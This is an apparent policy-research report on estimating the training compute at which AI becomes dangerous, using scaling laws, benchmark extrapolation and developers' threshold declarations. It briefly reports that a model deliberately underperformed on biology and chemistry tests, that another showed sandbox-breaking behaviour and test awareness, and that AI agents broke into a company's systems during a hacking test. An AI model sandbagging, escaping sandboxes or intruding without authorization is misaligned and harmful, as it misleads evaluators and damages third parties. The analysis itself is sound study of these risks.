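There are two rough estimates of the slowdown. Matthew Barnett suggested estimating it from a model's behavior. The original formula implies that an ideal judge needs about 7 tokens to recognize Chinchilla. If Chinchilla stays coherent for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown is between 10 and 50. Liu used a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time whether their partner was human. This gave a slowdown of 5 to 14, assuming all the bots were as good as GPT-4, though some ran on other models.

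A slowdown of 10 would raise the central estimate under the new fit by about four orders of magnitude, more than canceling the reduction from the better fit. Sharper judges raise the estimate because they are harder to fool, so the model needs more training to pass. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to use tools. Epoch AI has since tested three programs that detect AI-written text, and a judge equipped with a good one would raise the estimate further without any change in the model's ability to do harm.

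### A soft upper bound

Perfect imitation of humans would be sufficient for competence but isn't necessary. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in an obviously nonhuman style. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess model that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize as a machine. Most games are shorter than that, so the model must play at about grandmaster level. The compute used to train it is therefore an upper limit on what grandmaster chess requires, since another training method might use less.

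Using the original fit and a slowdown of 10, Liu estimates that scaling up GPT-4 until it could pass for a human over a 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

Matching a person's skill at predicting the next token would be a much lower bar, but it is too low because even small models already exceed it, as *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found.

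The bound is soft because it depends on the scaling law continuing to hold and on the chosen k and slowdown. It also depends on treating language as a process with stable statistics, in which any long sample is typical of the whole. According to the 2023 review, this may not be true of texts that report new discoveries. The review also notes that a model might write almost perfectly but make a rare, obvious mistake, in which case the average excess error poorly predicts how soon a judge will notice.

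Epoch wanted a central estimate, not a limit, so it made an ad hoc correction. On the logarithmic scale, it shrank the distance of every value from 10^25 FLOP to 5/7 of what it had been. An estimate of 10^35 becomes 10^32.1. (Epoch also adjusted the distribution for the fact that no transformative AI had appeared at about 10^25 FLOP.)

The correction has little effect at the compute levels where a cap is likely to be set. It leaves the probability below 10^25 unchanged, because no value crosses that point. With the original fit and Epoch's ranges for k and the slowdown, the probability at or below 10^27 rises only from about 12% to 15%, before the adjustment for existing models. If the true requirement is far below the imitation bound, this correction is too small at the levels that matter most for setting a cap.

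Matthew Barnett's personal distribution for transformative AI, from 2023, is centered near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He made it before the scaling law was refitted, by lowering the model's output by a few orders of magnitude because that output is an upper bound. His spread is less than half of what the inputs imply, so the extra confidence comes from his own judgment. If his distribution is a bell curve, it puts about 5% at or below 10^27 FLOP. If the compute requirement has since fallen by two-thirds each year, the center moves to about 10^30.6 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and the probability at or below 10^27 rises to 12%.

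### Choosing a length for a dangerous task

An analyst can adapt the method to a danger bar by replacing the scientific paper with a record of the dangerous task and estimating the length over which the record's parts depend on one another. The lengths in the next table are invented for illustration. The compute figures use the new fit and a slowdown of 53, and the last column assumes that the compute requirement fell to a third of its previous value each year from 2023.

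| Task | Invented k | FLOP, 2023 algorithms | FLOP, 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocol | 3,000 tokens | 10^27.7 | 10^26.3 |
| Network intrusion | 30,000 tokens | 10^33.3 | 10^31.9 |
| Research project | 300,000 tokens | 10^38.9 | 10^37.5 |

The first row falls within the range of proposed caps and the other two are far above it, but none of these figures is very reliable. The length of a finished document can be a poor measure of the thought behind it. A protocol of a few pages may come from months of failed experiments, so its true k could be much longer. An intrusion can have a shorter k than its full record suggests, because an attacker can work in phases and keep notes between them.

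To pass as human, a model must also avoid many giveaways that have no bearing on danger, since a cyberattack can succeed even if the victim can tell at once that an AI carried it out. And an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. So the compute at which models become dangerous for cyberattacks is probably well below the table's figure.

The opposite error is possible with a laboratory protocol. An expert may not be able to tell from reading one whether it would work, so a model might learn to write convincing protocols that fail. Passing for an expert would then not guarantee competence, and the estimate would no longer be an upper bound. The bound can also fail when the danger threshold is set above human ability, as with OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, because a perfect copy of an ordinary expert would still fall short. Even expert skill may require more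 compute than the formula suggests, because DeepMind fitted it to general internet text, most of which experts did not write.

Existing models suggest that the estimates are too high, at least for programming. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since 2023, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to between 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At a slowdown of 53, the new fit implies that these models could pass for human over roughly 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. But models in 2026 complete programming tasks that can involve far longer records of code and commands.

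Earlier generations of models support the same conclusion. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as their predecessor and were noticeably better. By the formula, 70 times the compute only about doubles the length over which a model can pass for human, but what people could do with the models seems to have grown by more than that.

### Reasoning models

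After training a model to imitate human text, developers now use reinforcement learning to train it to reason, rewarding correct answers. This phase can make the model better at mathematics or programming while making its writing less like a human's. Its error in predicting human text is then no longer a reliable sign of its ability. The Chinchilla formula also does not cover this phase of training.

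The omission was minor when reinforcement learning used little compute. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can reasoning models scale* that compute for reasoning training could catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. After that, it would grow only as fast as training compute in general.

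In Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025), Matthew Barnett presents reasoning models as a continuation of earlier innovations. On that view, an analyst can keep the Direct Approach, treat reinforcement learning as another efficiency gain, and shift the whole distribution toward lower compute. The upper bound still holds, but each such gain loosens it, and the method gives no way to calculate by how much. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found fairly strong evidence that the gain from reasoning was very large on some benchmarks, but called its estimates highly uncertain.

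## Extrapolating test scores against training compute

Testing models for dangerous abilities gives a more direct estimate of danger-onset compute than biological anchors or human imitation, which don't use such tests. Analysts plot the scores of existing models against their training compute and extend the curve to the score that counts as dangerous.

### Fitting the curve and inverting it

The analyst needs an evaluation that tracks the danger bar. For cyberattacks, it could be Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For automated AI research, it could be RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts at machine-learning engineering. The analyst also has to decide which score counts as crossing the bar.

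Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. To turn the S-curve into a straight line, the analyst converts each score p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit is 0 at a score of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. If the line rises by b logits for each order of magnitude of compute, then:

log₁₀(onset) = log₁₀(current compute) + (logit of the bar − logit of the current score)/b

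In an invented example, a model trained on 10^26 FLOP with 2026 algorithms scores 30%, the bar is 90% and the slope is 1.5. The score has to rise by 3.04 logits, which takes about two orders of magnitude more compute, so the onset is about 10^28 FLOP. With a slope of 1 it is about 10^29, and with a slope of 2 about 10^27.5. The bar matters as much as the slope, as the next table shows for the same model.

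| Slope (logits per order of magnitude) | Bar at 70% (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Bar at 90% (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Bar at 99% (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27.7 | 10^29.0 | 10^31.4 |
| 1.5 | 10^27.1 | 10^28.0 | 10^29.6 |
| 2 | 10^26.8 | 10^27.5 | 10^28.7 |

The bootstrap is a common way to turn the fitting error into a distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and solves for the onset. After thousands of repetitions, the share of results at or below a given compute level is the cumulative probability at that level. The distribution usually stretches further upward than downward because solving for the onset involves dividing by the slope. In the example, lowering the slope by 0.5 adds an order of magnitude to the onset, but raising it by 0.5 subtracts only half of one.

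### General ability as an intermediate step

Few models have scores on any one dangerous-capability test. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use the many models that have scores only on ordinary tests. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe. They then calculated the weighted averages of the scores that best account for the differences between models. The first, a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation.

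Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the logit of the score on a harder task rose linearly with general ability. They could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so the compute needed to reach a given score has to be estimated separately for each family.

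In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Each method starts from either training compute or release date and predicts the score either directly or through one of two intermediate measures, Ruan's general ability or Elo, a rating based on users' votes between the answers of two models. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models in all. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points of the benchmark score.

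| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through general ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

There were few such models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are themselves uncertain.

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Elo because developers no longer published training compute for most leading models. They expected models with well-designed tools and prompts to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They forecast the same month for matching experts on RE-Bench, but with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. If the compute of the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow by 1.8 orders of magnitude over the first interval and 4.7 over the second.

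A model's score also depends on its tools and prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale's simple setup and 62% with the best public one. At a slope of 1.5, this difference of 1.2 logits shifts the estimated onset by 0.8 orders of magnitude.

### Separating compute from time

Release date may have predicted scores better than compute did because it also reflects improvements in algorithms, data and post-training. These improvements came as compute grew, so the slope of a line fitted to scores against compute for models from different years includes their effect and is too steep.

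Suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given score to a third. If the slope fitted across several years is 1.5 logits per order of magnitude of compute, only about 0.84 of that comes from compute itself. In the invented example with a 90% bar, this correction raises the onset with 2026 algorithms from 10^28 to 10^29.6 FLOP. A run of 10^28 FLOP would cross the bar a little over three years later, with the algorithms of that time, if both trends continued.

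A government that relied on the steep slope would overestimate what a larger run could do today. It would also wrongly expect a cap of 10^26 FLOP to hold the score at 30% permanently. In the example, better methods alone would raise the score of a 10^26 FLOP run to about 76% after five years.

One remedy is to compare models from about the same date. Zhang and colleagues grouped open models into four periods and fitted a separate S-curve to each. When they used each curve to predict scores in the following period, its loss was about a fifth lower than that of a constant that ignored compute. So compute helps predict scores even among models of similar age, though less than one might expect. They tested the curves only within the range of compute already covered by the data, but estimating how much compute makes AI dangerous usually requires extrapolating beyond that range.

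### Slopes from model families

Another remedy is to measure the slope within one family, since its models differ in compute but share their algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score is an S-curve of the difference between them. (The published index uses another scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.)

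Among the leading models, capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added about 0.3 units of that, so crediting the entire rise to compute would make the slope of capability against compute more than twice as steep as it should be. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.28 to 0.46 units. GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4. At the Llama rates, another improvement of that size without better algorithms would take 2.3 to 3.8 orders of magnitude more compute.

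*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses model families to study time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At OpenAI, the horizon grew about as fast as the company's total research compute from 2018 to 2025. Taken at face value, the OpenAI trend implies that a tenfold longer horizon requires one order of magnitude more compute, but the trend within the two families implies that it requires 2.2 orders.

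Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon. Combined with their slopes for each model family, it implies that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 to 5.5. The low end matches Whitfill and colleagues' result, but it comes from Llama 3.1, which both teams used, so the agreement adds little evidence.

Few developers have released enough models of different sizes for this method, and those that have may have varied other things too. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. Whitfill and colleagues found that gains in test scores leveled off at the top of the range, and that correcting for this imbalance removed only part of the leveling off. If the rest is real, extrapolating in a straight line underestimates the compute at which models become dangerous.

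### Controlling for date and developer

A regression can use many more models if it estimates the effects of date and developer as well as compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times the compute raised the score by 0.79 logits. Among the major developers alone, the gain was 1.10 logits for smaller models and 0.47 for larger ones.

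These slopes show how uncertain the inversion can be, although MMLU-Pro is not a test of danger. In the invented example, closing the 3.04-logit gap to the bar would take 3.9 orders of magnitude more compute at the overall slope, 2.8 at the steepest and 6.5 at the shallowest. The slope for larger models seems the natural one for extrapolating upward, but it rests on only 61 models, and outsiders had to guess the compute of some. Random errors in the compute figures make a fitted slope too shallow, which makes the estimated onset too high.

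Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. After accounting for date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. These differences matter because a regression line describes an average model, while danger-onset compute is the least that any developer needs. If the 41-fold spread is symmetric around the line, a model at the 90th percentile would reach the bar with about 0.8 orders of magnitude less compute than the line predicts.

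### A cyber trend that broke within months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either trend implied.

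These revisions would have a large effect on an estimate of danger-onset compute. AISI put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. Suppose the danger bar is 40 hours, an invented figure 150 times as long, and the compute of the largest runs grows fourfold a year. With a doubling time of 8 months, the largest runs would reach the bar after growing by 2.9 orders of magnitude. With 4.7 months, they would need only 1.7. An analyst would have had to lower the estimate by 1.2 orders within three months, and the next two models suggested that even this was not enough. (Both figures assume that algorithms also keep improving.)

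The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out, so this standard check gave no sign that later models might depart from the trend. A bootstrap has the same weakness, because it resamples past models and cannot include a change that has not happened yet. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump. Either way, a distribution based on fitting error alone is too narrow, especially at the low end.

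Other data also show progress speeding up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested AI hacking ability with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. In Ho and colleagues' benchmark data, the growth rate of general capability almost doubled in 2024. An analyst who starts the trend line in 2019 will therefore get a slower trend, and usually a higher onset, than one who starts it in 2024.

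### Tests that stop measuring

AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI could calculate horizons only because it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, since success rates were too high without the limit.

Small errors in scores near the top of the scale can change the compute estimate a lot. The difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7 logits, or about half an order of magnitude of compute at a slope of 1.5. A few faulty questions could produce that difference. They could also keep even a perfect model below 100%, so some analysts estimate the curve's ceiling from the data. If the fitted ceiling is below the bar, the equation has no solution, and the analyst cannot tell whether the limit comes from the models or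 the test.

When a test is so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve and are little help in estimating where it will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason. The same error would place the start of the rise at too high a level of compute and make a cap look safer than it is. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports more stable S-curves after dropping the earliest part of training, but this helps only if enough later points remain to fit the curve.

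### From test scores to real harm

Even a precise score may not correspond to the harm that a cap is meant to prevent. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small company networks. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. But the networks had no active defenses, and the attacker started with access to them. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company, so the onset for real attacks may be higher than the test suggests. On the other hand, scores on the shorter tasks understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get from the same model, because those tasks limit tokens.

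The gap may be wider in biology. Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and leading models now do far better. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help that a researcher with a PhD can give in a laboratory. If the bar is matching experts' scores, the onset has already passed, but we can't tell from these scores whether models have met a bar set at expert help in the laboratory.

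An analyst can include this uncertainty by giving the bar a distribution instead of a single value. Developers' declarations that a model has crossed a danger threshold can help place the bar. In the invented example with a slope of 1.5, moving the bar from 70% to 99% shifts the onset by 2.5 orders of magnitude. This is more than the onset shifts between the shallowest and steepest slopes when the bar is 90%.

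### Missing compute figures

The inversion starts from the compute of an existing model, so an error of a factor of ten in that figure shifts the estimated onset by a factor of ten. Outsiders have only estimates of the compute for most leading closed models. Mertens and colleagues took model sizes and amounts of training data for 16 models from the independent website LifeArchitect.AI. This gave 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, which is about four times the top of the range of 10^26 to 10^27 for the largest runs of 2026. Mertens and colleagues' main findings held up when they left out those 16 models, but an extrapolation from GPT-4.5 would not be reliable.

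Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models spend on reasoning. The Llama and Qwen families behind the other slopes predate the wide use of reasoning training. These slopes may therefore not apply to the models that broke AISI's trend.

Analysts can partly get around the secrecy by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. When the developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, analysts can calculate the approximate training compute. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and that the gap was smaller for the later GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But some open-weight models learn from the output of larger ones, so their own training compute understates the compute it took to produce their abilities.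 Ho and colleagues excluded such models when they estimated algorithmic progress.

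## Observed capability jumps and developers' own danger findings

Researchers can extrapolate test scores to predict when a model will cross a danger threshold. Since 2025, developers have also named models that they think have crossed, or may have crossed, such a threshold. Each case narrows the range of training compute at which models could become dangerous, provided the compute used to train the named model is known.

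### How a crossing becomes evidence

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same methods. The model trained with compute a stays below the bar, and the model trained with compute b crosses it, so the onset lies between a and b. Let F(x) be the probability that a forecast gave to an onset at or below x. The forecast gave this outcome a probability of F(b) − F(a), which statisticians call the likelihood of the observation.

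For this bar, the analyst can simply keep the part of the distribution between a and b. The likelihood is more useful for bars that no model has crossed, because it helps show which forecasting method to trust.

In an invented example with 2026 algorithms, two methods forecast how much training compute a model needs to cross the same bar. Each forecast is a bell curve over the exponent with a standard deviation of 1.56 orders of magnitude, but the median is 10^27 FLOP for the first method and 10^30 for the second. Suppose a model trained on 10^25.5 FLOP then stays below the bar and one trained on 10^26.5 crosses it. Under the first method, the probability of onset was 37.4% by 10^26.5 FLOP and 16.8% by 10^25.5, so the probability of this outcome was 37.4% − 16.8% = 20.6%. Under the second method it was about 1%. An analyst who had trusted both methods equally should now put about 95% on the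 first.

When no model has crossed the bar, the largest model, trained with compute c, contributes 1 − F(c), the probability that crossing the bar takes more compute than c. If the model trained on 10^26.5 FLOP had also stayed below the bar, the second method would have done only modestly better, since it gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the first method gave it 63%.

If the two models in a bracket come from different dates, the analyst has to convert a and b into effective compute for the same year. The two models may also share a main training run, in which case a and b are nearly equal and the crossing came from post-training.

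The lower end, a, is also weaker evidence than the upper end, b. If a model stays below the bar, we learn only that one developer fell short with one training recipe, and Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency within single companies. The upper end is firm but probably too high. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers who spend most on compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. We know from those developers' models that b is enough compute, but a more efficient developer might have needed much less. A cautious analyst can ignore a and use F(b) alone, which in the example favors the first method by 30 to 1.

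### The cases so far

The table lists the main cases. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

| Date | Model and finding | Basis | Last model below the bar | Best compute figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: safeguards for the danger now called CB-1 | Precaution | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None; Claude 3.7 Sonnet under 10^26 (2025 algorithms) |
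| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: High in biology | Precaution | OpenAI o3 | None; the older GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 (2023 algorithms) |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cyber | Precaution, after it passed three tests | GPT-5.2-Codex | None for either |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: completes an AISI network range | Demonstrated in simulation | Claude Opus 4.6 | None for either |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cyber | Company's judgment, with working exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | None for either |
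| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2: below CB-2 | Company's judgment, with expert trials | No model has crossed | None |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute of any model in the second column. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who reported that Anthropic had told him the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Even if OpenAI published a total for Astra, an analyst would have to decide whether to count those models' operations.

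The cases still give a rough upper limit on the training compute needed for dangerous capabilities. The largest training runs of 2026 used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, so Mythos Preview and Astra probably used no more than about 10^27. If Astra is at OpenAI's Critical level, then about 10^27 FLOP or less is enough to reach that level with 2026 algorithms, and the highest proposed cap would not have prevented it.

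The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B helps set the lower end of the bracket. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the model stayed below High in biology and cyber even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful tasks. MIRI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For High in biology with 2025 algorithms, the bracket might therefore run from 5 × 10^24 to somewhere below 10^27 FLOP, a range of up to 2.3 orders of magnitude.

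### Precaution and demonstration

OpenAI applied both "High" labels in the table without being sure that the models had crossed the threshold. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the label because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and a series of small gains could add up to crossing the threshold. Outside experts rated the model about as good as a specialist on questions of knowledge, but found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. On a test of repairing laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert. OpenAI labeled GPT-5 on the same grounds a few weeks later.

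OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a model must pass before the company considers rating it High for cybersecurity, though passing them is not sufficient. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. Of 15 simulated network attacks, it could complete 53% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of multi-stage challenges from Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite than the system card, saying that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

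Suppose OpenAI would certainly label a model that has crossed the bar, and would label one that has not with a probability of 30%. The likelihood of seeing the label is then F(b) − F(a) + 0.3 × (1 − F(b)). In the invented example, the first method's advantage drops from 20:1 to 1.3:1. An analyst who records precautionary labels as confirmed crossings will be far too sure that the onset is low.

Astra is a stronger case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that it was. In the meantime, experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The published evidence covers fewer systems than OpenAI's definition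 of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

Findings that a model is below a threshold also have problems. In Anthropic's CB-2 trials, no report that experts produced with a model's help has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated CB-2 threshold among its changes. To combine findings from before and after such a change, an analyst must check the old results against the new definition.

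A model might also do worse on a test than it could. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. If such a model hides an ability, the analyst will set a too high.

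### A company's bar and catastrophic harm

A developer's threshold marks the point at which it wants stronger safeguards. A catastrophe also requires someone who intends harm, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and does the physical work. When MIRI wrote its draft, it thought that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it, though it knew that companies could no longer rule out that their models would give substantial help with weapons. The same model can therefore count as having crossed OpenAI's threshold but not MIRI's.

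The best direct test of the biology bar is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

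The trial took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI first applied its High label in biology. It is evidence that models of that generation had not reached the threshold, and that the July 2025 entry in the table may be a false alarm. The evidence is inconclusive, because the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

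In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, its highest risk level. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it shows that a model can do unauthorized damage before its developer rates it that high.

### Jumps and how far analysts can foresee them

Bracketing a crossing doesn't show whether it was predictable. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some crossings are not. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, language models did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until Google trained one with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP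 (2022 algorithms).

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the choice of metric. In a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. When the team rescored the same answers with partial-credit metrics, performance usually improved smoothly.

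AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows both patterns in one experiment. The institute's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, which looks like steady progress. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

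Schaeffer's argument therefore lets analysts forecast a jump by extrapolating the number of steps, but only if they know in advance which steps a real attack involves.

Later papers differ on how much of the effect the metric explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the jump appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about one year's growth in the largest training runs. That much warning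 would be useful to a developer, but most caps have to hold for longer than a year.

Developers have foreseen some threshold crossings. In November 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicted that the company's models would reach High in cyber in the near future, and OpenAI applied the label three months later. Other crossings came as a surprise, including the two models that broke AISI's cyber trend. A later version of one of them, Mythos Preview, did better still on the simulated networks, and AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new model release. A curve of scores against training compute cannot predict such a jump when compute has barely changed.

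An analyst can allow for unforeseen jumps by adding them to the smooth trend. In another invented example, with 2026 algorithms, the onset is at 10^28 FLOP on the smooth trend, with a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude. The analyst then adds a 20% chance that a jump will lower the onset by two orders of magnitude.

| | Smooth trend only | With a 20% chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Median onset (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | 10^28 | 10^27.75 |
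| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP | 0.6% | 10.5% |

The median hardly moves, but the risk remaining under a cap of 10^26 FLOP grows about 17-fold. Progress can also stall for longer than the trend implies, which widens the upper end of the distribution but makes little difference to a low cap. Estimates of the size and frequency of jumps should come from the record of how far past forecasts missed. That record is short for dangerous capabilities, so the 20% in such a calculation is mostly a judgment.

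## Asking experts for the compute level

Estimates based on brains, scaling laws and test scores all contain guessed numbers, such as Cotra's weights or the chance of a sudden jump. Structured expert elicitation collects such guesses as probability distributions and, where possible, checks how accurate the experts are. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. They could also ask a panel directly how much training compute makes AI dangerous. Nobody appears to have published such an elicitation, so the evidence on how well it would work comes from related questions.

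The analyst first defines the quantity so precisely that it has a single correct answer. The experts then practice on questions whose answers the analyst knows, to learn how often the truth falls outside the ranges they give. Next, each expert privately states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of danger-onset compute as powers of ten. An expert who answers 25, 28 and 32 has a median of 10^28 FLOP and sees a 5% chance of an onset at or below 10^25. The experts answer before any discussion so that they don't follow the most confident speaker. They then compare their numbers and reasons, and each revises their answers privately. Finally, the analyst combines the revised answers.

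Asking only for a best guess would be simpler but less accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the forecasts of 530 experts in 49 studies with the true answers. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as the error from combining their full distributions and taking the median of the result. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that a few errors in point forecasts are so extreme that an average may never converge, so a bigger panel may not solve the problem.

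### Four protocols

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Route to one answer |
|---|---|---|
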